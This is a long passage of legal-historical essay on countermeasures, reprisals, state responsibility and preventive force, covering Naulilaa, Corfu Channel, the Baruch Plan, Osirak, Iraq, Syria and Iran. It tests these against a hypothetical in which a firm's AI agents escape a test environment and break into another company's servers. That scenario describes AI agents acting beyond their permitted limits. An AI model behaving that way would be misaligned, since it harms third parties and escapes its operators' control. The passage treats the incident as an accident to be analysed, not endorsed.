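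The founders of the United Nations kept part of the Mosul rule. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. The duty does not cover votes on enforcement measures, which a party that is a permanent member can still veto, and in recent decades members have seldom insisted on abstention even where it is required. A coalition that heard Y's complaint against X could easily adopt the full Mosul rule and count neither X's vote nor Y's. It would still have to decide how to treat the vote of a third member whose chip industry would benefit if X lost.

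### Avenging a wrong and proving one

In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, a party of Germans from South West Africa crossed into Portuguese Angola. At the frontier post of Naulilaa, a mistranslated conversation turned into a confrontation, and the Portuguese shot dead a German official and two officers. German troops then destroyed several Portuguese posts. Germany later defended the attacks as a reprisal, the older name for an otherwise unlawful act, often violent, by a state in response to a wrong.

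In 1928 the arbitrators rejected the defence because Portugal had committed no wrong (the deaths came from a misunderstanding), Germany had not asked for satisfaction before attacking, and its response was far too severe. In a passage quoted by the International Law Commission, the tribunal added that even if a reprisal need not roughly match the offence, one out of all proportion to it is certainly unlawful.

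The Germans in Africa probably sincerely believed that the Portuguese had murdered their colleagues. Vitoria would have excused them from punishment because of that belief, and perhaps from paying much of the compensation. The arbitrators asked whether Portugal had actually committed a wrong, and Germany owed compensation because Portugal had not. Y would be in Germany's position if it retaliated for what it believed was a deliberate attack, but A's agents had actually escaped through a software fault that nobody could reasonably have found.

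In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had been wronged but still broke international law by collecting the evidence itself. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel over Albania's objections and cut loose 22 mines. Britain argued that it needed the mines as evidence and that somebody might otherwise have removed them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. But the judges also held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. They called the supposed right to intervene for evidence "the manifestation of a policy of force" and observed that only the most powerful states could use it.

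The court did not exclude the evidence, however, and Albania's only remedy for the sweep was a declaration that it had been unlawful. Such a declaration would do little to deter a state from unlawfully gathering evidence that helps it win a case. If Y thought A was about to erase the logs of its test, Y might well break into A's computers to copy them.

The judges did offer victims a lawful alternative. A victim can seldom collect direct proof inside another state's territory, so the judges allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. If X refused to release A's logs, a tribunal could draw conclusions from the traces on B's servers. But it could not assume that X knew about the agents merely because A ran them in X's territory.

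### Air routes and a river

By 1978 the Charter had long since banned reprisals that use force, and the next important case was a dispute between the United States and France over an air route. Pan American wanted to fly passengers from the American west coast to Paris and move them to a smaller aircraft in London. France refused to allow the change, and French police stopped passengers from leaving the plane at Orly airport. The United States, which thought a 1946 agreement permitted the change, ordered an end to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The two governments then went to arbitration.

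The tribunal decided that Pan American was entitled to change aircraft and Washington to retaliate. It remarked that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", which resembles Vattel's view. But France had in fact broken the agreement, and the International Law Commission warns against concluding that a mistaken belief in a breach would have justified retaliation. A state may therefore judge first, but a tribunal that later hears the case can overrule it.

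The arbitrators were rather lenient about proportion. The ban hurt the French carriers more than the refusal had hurt Pan American, but the arbitrators thought it fair to consider the principle at stake as well, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. They concluded that the response was not clearly disproportionate, but admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence for more than a rough estimate. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts. If the principle at stake can justify a heavier response, Y will have that justification in nearly every dispute about an AI accident, because the outcome will set a precedent for the next.

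The International Court was stricter in 1997, in a dispute about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build them together at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared environmental damage, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court found that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, and the court found this response out of proportion to the injury. In assessing proportionality, it considered the kind of right Hungary had lost as well as the amount of damage.

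Hungary had also pleaded necessity, a defence for a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to escape a grave and imminent peril. The judges accepted that the defence exists but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. They added that a state claiming necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for it are met, whereas Suárez's prince judged his own necessity. A government that destroyed A's data centre because of what A's next model might do would have to persuade somebody else that the danger was real and imminent.

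### What the 2001 articles allow

The International Law Commission drew heavily on these cases for its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in December 2001, and courts often rely on them. In its final commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) admits that countermeasures are open to abuse and that the inequality of states makes this worse. A small country can suspend an aviation agreement with a large one, but it will probably suffer more than the large country does.

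Because countermeasures serve only to induce compliance, the injured state must first demand that the other state stop its breach and repair the damage. It must then give notice of its planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though in practice one letter may cover all three steps. The commission makes an exception for urgent steps to preserve the injured state's rights, because the other state could empty its bank accounts within hours of receiving a warning.

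If the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures, since the court can protect that state's rights in the meantime. According to the United Nations summary, the president of the Permanent Court ordered temporary protection for Belgians in China in January 1927, after China had renounced a treaty with Belgium. The Security Council does not count as a court for this purpose. Nor does an arbitration tribunal that has not yet been appointed, so a state cannot escape countermeasures merely by promising to arbitrate. If the wrongdoing state stops cooperating with the court, the injured state can resume its countermeasures.

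A state taking countermeasures must still meet some obligations, whatever the other state has done. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats, whom the commission thought would otherwise become resident hostages. It must also follow any dispute settlement procedure it has agreed with the other state. It does not have to retaliate in kind, although a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. But Y may not answer a break-in at a hospital in its territory with a break-in at one of X's hospitals.

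The preference for reversible measures is less strict. The International Law Commission accepts that some side effects will be permanent, such as the bankruptcy of a company that depended on a suspended trade agreement, but irreparable damage to the wrongdoer itself could amount to punishment. The commission also treats a clearly excessive measure as a sign that the state taking it wanted to punish.

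These rules assume that pressure works. Lawfare's *A Cyber Persistence Way to Countermeasures* contends that it usually does not work against states that conduct constant hacking campaigns, and that retorsion has a poor record too. The article proposes to redefine countermeasures so that an injured state could use them to limit the offender's opportunities to do harm, rather than to persuade it to comply. This may be realistic about hackers, but under the present rule X can end a countermeasure by complying with its obligations. If Y only had to show that a measure made X less capable, the measure could continue for as long as X had any capacity left, which was also the problem with Vattel's coalition against the mischievous nation.

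### The end of state crimes

For two decades, the commission had planned something closer to punishment. In 1976 it adopted a draft article, proposed by its rapporteur Roberto Ago, that separated ordinary wrongs from the "international crimes" of states. Its examples of such crimes were aggression, colonial domination by force, slavery, genocide, apartheid and massive pollution of the air or sea. Supporters thought it absurd to put genocide in the same legal category as a breach of a fishing agreement.

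The commission dropped the category of state crimes before it finished its draft. Several governments opposed it, and the draft attached no properly criminal consequences to such crimes. James Crawford, the last rapporteur, argued that a real criminal law for states would need clearly defined offences, an investigator acting for all states, a fair trial, suitable penalties and a way for the state to clear its name afterwards. Most of these requirements resemble Hobbes's conditions for punishment, and none of them had been met.

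The surviving rule covers serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can override, such as the ban on genocide. All states must cooperate by lawful means to end such a breach, and none may recognise its results or help to maintain it. They have no power to impose a penalty. Individuals can still go to prison for genocide or aggression if a court has jurisdiction over them. A careless AI test is neither a state crime nor an international crime, and it would not become one if the coalition called it a crime.

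### States that were not injured

In the 1970 Barcelona Traction case, the International Court of Justice said that a state owes some obligations to all other states (erga omnes), so any of them may complain of a breach. Its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Article 48 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility lets uninjured states invoke these obligations. They can demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer compensate the victims, but they can't collect anything for themselves, which is close to Locke's view of reparation.

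Locke also let people punish wrongs that had not injured them. Article 54 refers only to "lawful measures", which leaves open whether uninjured states may take even countermeasures. The commission's survey of state practice shows why it left the question open. The United States banned trade with Uganda in 1978 over genocide there. Western governments suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines in 1981 without following the procedures in the treaties that governed those rights. The European Community and others banned Argentine imports in 1982 after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, though in that case Britain, the injured state, had asked for help.

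In 1998 the British government decided to stop Yugoslav flights because of the crisis in Kosovo. It first planned to give the twelve months' notice that its aviation agreement required, but then stopped the flights immediately, stating that President Milošević had "forfeited the right of his Government" to insist on notice. Locke similarly argued that criminals forfeit rights through their crimes. Yugoslavia called the measures unlawful and discriminatory.

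The commission found no clearly recognised right in these few examples, but the case for one is stronger now. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the invasion of Ukraine, and many lawyers could explain the freeze only as a countermeasure by states that Russia had not attacked. Estonia argued in 2019 that states should be able to take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyber operation, while France took the opposite view that year. Estonia's position is understandable, because a small state cannot deter a large one on its own. But it would also give every rival of X a pretext to act against X by claiming to help Y.

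### The trade rule against judging for oneself

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted a much stricter rule. A member that thinks another has broken a trade agreement must take the complaint to the organisation's dispute system and may not make its own finding of breach. If it wins and the other member does not comply, it needs authorisation to retaliate, and the retaliation must be equivalent to what it has lost.

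In 1999 a WTO panel examined Section 301, an American law that let US officials decide for themselves that a foreign country had violated its trade obligations. The panel considered the law's wording a threat to the WTO system. It let the law stand only because the United States promised not to make such findings before WTO proceedings ended.

Powerful states will sometimes give up the right to judge their own disputes, at least when they expect to gain from everyone else giving it up too, but they may later change their minds. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it lost its quorum in December 2019. After that, the losing party could stall a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case. An AI treaty could copy the WTO's ban on members deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules, but it would need to ensure that no single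 member could leave its court without judges.

### Which rule does an unsafe deployment break?

All of this law applies only once a state has broken an obligation. Firm A is not a state, and no widely accepted treaty forbids companies from losing control of their agents. Y therefore has to connect the break-in to X, either by attributing it to X or by finding something X itself did wrong.

Attribution is the legal test for whether conduct counts as a state's own. A state answers for its officials and agencies, for bodies that use governmental powers, for people acting under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts. If X's defence ministry had run the agents, X could not avoid responsibility by showing that they disobeyed their instructions, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. A program is not an official, but it would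 be strange if a ministry could avoid responsibility by delegating to software.

A private firm's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control over the operations in question. A subsidy or a large government contract would therefore be nowhere near enough to attribute A's test to X. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, concludes that states may finance or benefit from harmful AI operations run by private companies without being legally responsible for them. X would not adopt the test as its own by staying silent afterwards. In the case about the American hostages in Tehran, the court treated the occupation of the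 embassy as Iran's own act only once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it.

Y has a better argument from due diligence, which is a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm others. In the Corfu Channel case, the court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Under this argument, X would be responsible for its own inaction rather than for the break-in. A claims commission drew this distinction in 1925, in a case about an American mine superintendent murdered in Mexico by a dismissed employee. The authorities had made little effort to catch the killer. The commission ordered Mexico to compensate the widow and children for that failure, but did not hold it responsible for the murder.

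X's responsibility depends heavily on when it learned of the danger. Before the test, X may not have known that agents could escape from A's systems, and due diligence does not require a government to foresee everything. If X learned of the break-in while it was still going on and could have made A shut the agents down, its failure to do so was probably a breach. If X learned a week later, Y has the weaker complaint that X did nothing to investigate or prevent a repetition. A second escape through the same fault would be much harder for X to excuse.

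Even this depends on a rule that governments dispute. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, holds that due diligence binds states online. But UN reports list a very similar duty among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, and some governments deny that it is law. Mondaq adds that AI models are often too opaque for anyone to say what reasonable care would have required. That is true of some failures, but a test environment with an open route to the internet is a fairly ordinary security failure.

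The International Court's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 strengthens the argument for a broader duty. The court held that states must use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including by regulating private companies. A government that fails to curb emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production, may commit a wrong of its own. The duty is owed to all states, so even states that have suffered no special injury may complain.

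If a state must control its oil companies to protect people abroad, it could plausibly have a duty to control its AI companies too. But the opinion rests on climate treaties, decades of environmental practice and a strong scientific consensus about the damage, and AI has nothing comparable to any of these. The opinion is also more useful for dangers that everyone shares than for an injury to a particular victim, such as a break-in at B.

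Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States have accepted the principle in treaties on climate, the sea and biodiversity.
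2. They have extended it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it is no longer only an environmental rule.
3. It is therefore a general principle of international law, and it covers uncertain threats to human life.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect life, so they must act against a possible threat of extinction even while experts disagree about it.

The second and third steps are the most doubtful, and the article cites authorities against them. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general law. Arie Trouwborst, an environmental lawyer, thinks that outside treaties the principle applies only to the environment. The best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, mentions only "cost-effective measures". Critics such as Cass Sunstein object that the principle can forbid both action and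 inaction, since both carry risks. For example, banning a model that could have found new medicines may not be the cautious choice.

Druzin and colleagues also maintain that existing laws deal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and do not address extinction. If the argument succeeds, then, nearly every state with an AI industry would seem to be in breach, including Y and most of the coalition. These states and X could accuse each other of the same failure. Grotius's rule that an equally guilty party should not punish would then disqualify most of the governments able to act. The duty would be more useful as a reason for a state to regulate its own companies than as a ground for accusing another state.

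### Three responses to X

Suppose Y can show a breach. X knew the agents were still inside B's servers and could have made A stop them, but did not. B lost $20 million, and X now refuses to pay or to investigate. Y considers banning exports of advanced chips to X, freezing A's bank accounts in Y, and launching a cyber operation to erase A's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

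| Condition | Chip export ban | Asset freeze | Deletion of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach by X | Not needed if Y owes X no duty to sell | Needed if the freeze breaks a duty to X | Needed |
| Demand, notice and an offer to talk | Not needed if lawful anyway | Needed, but Y can freeze first if the money may leave | Needed, though a warning lets A make copies |
| Proportion to the injury | No legal limit if lawful anyway | Met if the sum is near $20 million | Very doubtful |
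| Reversible | Mostly | Yes, with interest | Only if A has a backup |
| No force or violation of basic rights | Met, with care for essential services | Met, with exceptions for wages and medical needs | Uncertain |
| Ends when X complies | Not required if lawful anyway | Yes | Impossible |
| Open to members that were not injured | Yes, if each owes X no duty to sell | Unsettled | No better case than Y's |

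More careful planning would not fix the problem with deletion. If A has a backup, it reloads the model and Y has achieved very little. If A has no backup, the loss may be permanent, and X cannot recover the model for A by paying B or opening an investigation. Once nothing X does can undo the measure, Y is preventing future harm or punishing past harm rather than inducing compliance, and the law of countermeasures does not cover prevention or punishment.

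Deletion is also hard to reconcile with the other conditions. A model may have cost far more than $20 million to train, and the hospital that relies on it did nothing wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether erasing data is a use of force, and the answer may depend on whether the effects resemble those of a physical attack. Y could instead encrypt the weights and give X the key once X complied. That would be reversible, although ransomware gangs use the same method. If the agents were attacking hospitals in Y at the time, Y might be able to plead necessity or self-defence, but it would have to meet the conditions of those defences.

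The freeze fits the rules best. Y might not need a countermeasure, because B could ask a court in Y to hold the money as security for its claim. If Y's government freezes the money itself, it may break an investment treaty that protects A's property, and it must then justify the freeze as a countermeasure to X's breach. But the money belongs to A, not X. In disputes over a Mexican tax on soft drinks, one investment tribunal thought a state's countermeasure against another government could in principle defeat the rights of that country's investors, while another held that investors had rights of their own that a countermeasure could not defeat.

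Y must also limit the size of the freeze. Holding $2 billion until X pays $20 million would suggest that Y intended to punish X. If the agents were gone and X agreed to submit the dispute to a court with binding powers, Y would have to release the account once the judges were available to hear a request for protection.

The chip ban looks mildest, since Y is only declining to sell. If no treaty forbids the ban, it is retorsion, and Y can impose it without a breach by X and without giving notice or proof. WTO members normally may not ban exports to one another, so if both states are members, Y would have to rely on an exception for essential security interests. Governments disagree about how far a state may judge those interests for itself. If the exception applies, Y could refuse to sell X any chips for ten years because of a break-in that X had nothing to do with.

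This is a large gap in the law. The ban could do many times more economic damage than a freeze on A's accounts, and the damage would fall on companies and universities in X that had never heard of A. International lawyers have good reason not to force states to trade with countries they distrust. But where only a few countries can make a product that everybody needs, the freedom not to sell it gives a judge with a stake in the dispute nearly all the power that the rules on countermeasures deny him. Y could choose to publish its evidence and say what X must do to end the ban, but the general law would require this only if the ban were a countermeasure.

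## 1946 to 2026: acting against another state's nuclear programme

A government cannot justify destroying a foreign laboratory as a countermeasure, because countermeasures may not involve force. It needs some other authority, and states have argued since 1946 over what that could be in the case of nuclear programmes. The draft AI treaty proposed in 2025 relies on those precedents.

### The Baruch Plan

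In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy in a speech that month. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make material for a bomb, and license and inspect less dangerous work. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the authority was working and the treaty had fixed punishments for violators.

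One of Baruch's five punishable offences was running a dangerous project without a licence, so a laboratory could commit an international crime without harming anyone. Baruch thought this rule would also make cheating easier to detect. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out its purpose. The Spectator (1946) likewise argued that inspection alone was not enough, because inspectors would not always know what to look for.

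The most controversial part was Baruch's demand that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to block punishment in atomic cases. He argued there would be no time for long debates. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant from the authority might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The speech was well received, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as unrealistic.

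Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and detailed controls later, while the United States wanted the controls first, so each was asking the other to take the first risk. On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on vetoes. A newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives the vote as ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

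In February 1947, Gromyko told the UN Security Council that violators should certainly not go unpunished, but he insisted that only the Council could punish them, and only with the agreement of all five great powers (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He was more flexible about inspection, and said that the body in charge of it could take some decisions by majority. In another speech that year, reported in *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past), he warned that the majority in the control body might be one-sided and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill.

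Gromyko had reason to expect this, since the ten votes for the report came from the United States and countries mostly friendly to it. But his own proposal was no fairer, because it would have let every great power block its own punishment. He called that objection groundless but did not explain how the Council could ever punish a permanent member. He may not have wanted a fairer tribunal. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Even so, a government negotiating in good faith could have objected to a court made up of its rival's friends.

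The system states eventually built is closer to Gromyko's division of labour than to Baruch's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and accounts for the material in them, under rules called safeguards. Its board can find, by a vote that no member can veto, that a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The board can then cut off the agency's assistance and report the country to the Security Council, but cannot impose sanctions or order an attack.

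### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two generally accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force if it finds a threat to peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state initially decides for itself whether Article 51 applies, but must immediately report its actions to the Council.

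Building a reactor is not an armed attack, so governments that bomb one usually claim to be defending themselves in advance. The traditional test for this claim comes from the burning of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and killed at least one American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test, maintained that the raid had passed it, and expressed regret. Webster let the matter rest, but the two governments never agreed on whether Britain had met the test.

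The Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's test in 1946 to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall a British landing. The judges rejected both this claim and the argument that Germany alone could decide what its defence required. They held that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication if international law was ever to be enforced. This is a good principle, but the four main victors had appointed the judges, and two of those victors, Britain and France, had planned their own troop landings in Norway.

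Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows any self-defence before an attack begins. Some governments accept it when an attack is imminent, and a few think a threat can count as imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass, even if the attack may be years away. This broader view is understandable in a small country that a single bomb could ruin. However, outsiders can seldom check a government's belief that it will have no better opportunity later, though they can often check whether an attack is about to start.

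Y might pass Webster's test if A's agents were attacking hospitals in Y from a data centre in X, nothing milder than force could stop them, and the cyber attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack. A's plan to train a model next year would not meet the test.

### Osirak

The Security Council did not clearly authorise any of the best-known attacks on suspected weapons programmes. They differ much more in what independent inspectors had found beforehand:

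| Attack | Attackers' main claim | What inspectors had found | How others responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Self-defence against a future bomb | No breach of safeguards | Unanimous condemnation by the Council |
| The United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Enforcing Iraq's duty to disarm | Iraq was not cooperating fully | Protests from Russia and China |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Enforcing earlier Council resolutions | No sign of a revived nuclear programme, but open questions about other weapons | Deep division, with no verdict from the Council |
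| Western strikes on Syria, 2017 and 2018 | Deterring chemical attacks | Nothing yet on who was responsible | Wide support in the West, condemnation from Russia |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Self-defence against a coming bomb | A breach of safeguards, but no proof of a current weapons programme | Western sympathy for Israel, condemnation from Russia and China |
| The United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Removing the threat from Iran and its government | No proof of a systematic weapons effort, but limited access | Ambiguity from Britain, France and Germany |

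Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Israel claimed Iraq meant to make nuclear bombs there and that a later raid, on a working reactor, could have spread radiation over the city. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had accepted inspections. Israel had not joined the treaty, and many governments believed it already had nuclear weapons.

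Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA, so it evidently thought, as Grotius had, that the accuser's own conduct mattered. But it imposed no penalty, and Israel paid no compensation.

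Defenders of the raid point out that inspectors discovered a large secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991, so the IAEA's clean report of 1981 proved little about Iraq's intentions. But much of that programme dates from after the raid, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Israel may have been right about Saddam Hussein's ambitions, but a reactor that had not started could not produce a bomb for years, so this was not the kind of emergency that Webster described.

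### Iraq and its inspectors

Iraq is a harder case for critics of self-appointed enforcers, because the Security Council itself had found Iraq in breach. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a special commission inspected the other two. In December 1998 the head of that commission reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The United States and Britain began a four-day bombing campaign while Council members were still discussing the report.

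The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breach of its disarmament obligations had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force, which had allowed a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Russia and China replied that only the Council could decide what followed from a breach. Russia and China had the better argument, because the Council had authorised the earlier war for a different purpose. If a breach could revive that authorisation, any member with the military means could decide alone when to use it.

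The bombing also deprived the Council of its inspectors, who had left Iraq just before it and did not return for almost four years. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission to spy on Iraq. Iraq had often used this accusation to excuse its obstruction, and the excuse now looked much more reasonable. The Council replaced the commission with a new one at the end of the year.

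The argument about reviving an old permission to use force returned in 2003. In November 2002 the Council had unanimously found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and given it a final opportunity to comply. The American ambassador assured the other members that the resolution contained no hidden triggers for war, though he also said that it did not stop a state from enforcing the Council's demands. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised in March 2003 that a further resolution would be the safest course. When none came, he asked whether the prime minister, Tony Blair, was satisfied that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair's office replied that this was his unequivocal view. Blair, who wanted to join the invasion, thus made one of the findings his government relied on to call it lawful.

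On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that after three months of inspections it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, still had unanswered questions but said the remaining work would take months rather than years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators afterwards found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

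### Syria and punishment under other names

In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield after a chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhun. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States, Britain and France struck Syria together. *War and punitivity under anarchy* (Wagner and Werner, 2018) argues that these strikes were partly punishment. It argues that governments still want to punish despite the ban on punitive war, so they now fit punishment into arguments about self-defence or rescuing civilians.

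Much of their evidence comes from leaders' statements. The White House complained in 2018 of chemical attacks going "unpunished", and the British prime minister, Theresa May, said the strikes were a message to anyone who thought they could use such weapons with impunity. Wagner and Werner find the same mixture in 1986, when the United States bombed Libya after a bomb in a Berlin nightclub killed two Americans. The United States claimed self-defence as its legal basis, but President Reagan also spoke of changing Colonel Gaddafi's "criminal behavior". The raids killed an estimated 37 Libyans, and the UN General Assembly condemned them.

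They also suggest why defence and punishment mix so easily. If self-defence were only about survival, the defender would not have to show that another state had done wrong. In practice, most governments expect it to show that a state was behind the attack. Because the ban on force protects every state, one that resists such an attack can also claim to be enforcing the law for the whole world. This argument is persuasive, and it explains how an honest government might begin by defending itself and go on to punish its enemy.

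Punitive language is weaker evidence of a punitive purpose than the sign Keating pointed to, the lack of any demand that the target could meet. Leaders may talk about crime because voters respond to it. Wagner and Werner also define punishment broadly, as any harm inflicted in response to the violation of a norm, which would include an asset freeze that ends as soon as the target complies.

The crisis of 2013 shows the difference. After a chemical attack near Damascus, the American, British and French governments threatened strikes. The House of Commons rejected military action after more than seven hours of debate, in which one Conservative member worried about "a new doctrine of punishment as a reason for going to war". Britain backed out, and its allies held off too. Wagner and Werner take this retreat as a sign that the plan was more about punishment than rescue, but a government can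 also lose a vote on a rescue. The outcome is more informative, because the threat of punishment became a way of making Syria comply. Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its declared stockpile, and the strikes did not take place.

The 2017 and 2018 strikes came with no such offer, and Syria could have done nothing to shorten them. They probably had some preventive purpose, since they targeted an airfield and chemical weapons sites, but they look much more like punishment than the 2013 bargain does.

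In both 2017 and 2018, the states that fired missiles at Syria acted before any international body had decided who was responsible for the chemical attacks. UN and chemical weapons investigators blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Sheikhun attack in October 2017, six months after the American strike. The next month Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, so nobody had the authority to assign blame when the 2018 attack took place. Gromyko had been willing to let inspectors decide some matters by majority, but his successors used the veto to end the investigators' mandate. Chemical weapons inspectors were just arriving in Damascus when the Western missiles struck in 2018, and their organisation did not attribute that year's chemical attack to the Syrian air force until 2023. The veto gives the Western governments a fair excuse for relying on their own evidence in 2018, but it does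 not explain why they could not wait a few days for the team that was already on its way.

### Iran: what the agency found and what the attackers inferred

By May 2025 the IAEA had found that Iran held about 409 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and no other country without such weapons was producing 60% material. The agency had also concluded that undeclared material at three sites came from a secret, organised nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It reported no credible signs that such a programme still existed, but could not confirm that all of Iran's nuclear work was peaceful. On 12 June its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations.

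Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel said that Iran had recently taken steps towards building a weapon and would soon be impossible to stop. The uranium could have supplied about nine bombs if Iran had enriched it further, which might have taken only weeks. Making a usable weapon would have taken longer, and Iran first had to decide to do it. The agency had measured Iran's capacity, but the attackers inferred its intention. Israel cited secret intelligence but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check it. A few days into the war, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

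The inference had some basis, because Iran had no convincing civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%, and it had a record of concealment. Inspectors who can measure uranium still cannot tell what a leader intends to do with it, so proof of intention might arrive too late. Vattel would have counted Iran's past concealment against it. But he would also have told its enemies to ask for guarantees before attacking, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after Israel attacked.

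Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and some Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. By November the agency could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. The strikes had badly damaged Iran's facilities, but they had also led Iran to cut off the best source of evidence about what remained.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, notes that talks in Geneva had ended two days earlier with an agreement to keep negotiating. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and one reportedly killed nearly a hundred children at a girls' school in Minab. Khachatryan argues that neither exception to the ban on force applied, because the Council had authorised nothing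 and Iran was not attacking anyone.

Khachatryan describes the illegality as beyond dispute, which goes too far. Israel had argued in 2025 that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and so would not need a fresh attack to justify each operation. Khachatryan replies that any earlier Iranian attack had long since ended. He also cites the American intelligence chief's testimony that Iran was not building a weapon, but she testified in March 2025, before the first war and before inspectors lost track of the uranium. By 2026, nobody outside Iran could be sure what it was doing. That uncertainty counts against the attackers, since they had to show that an attack was imminent. President Trump also named a change of government as an aim, which even a sound argument for destroying centrifuges would not have justified.

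Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported the strikes. Khachatryan thinks such responses let the attacking state alone decide what another state may do in future. One joint statement and Australia's support do not change the Charter, but they differ greatly from the response in 1981, when even the United States voted to condemn Israel.

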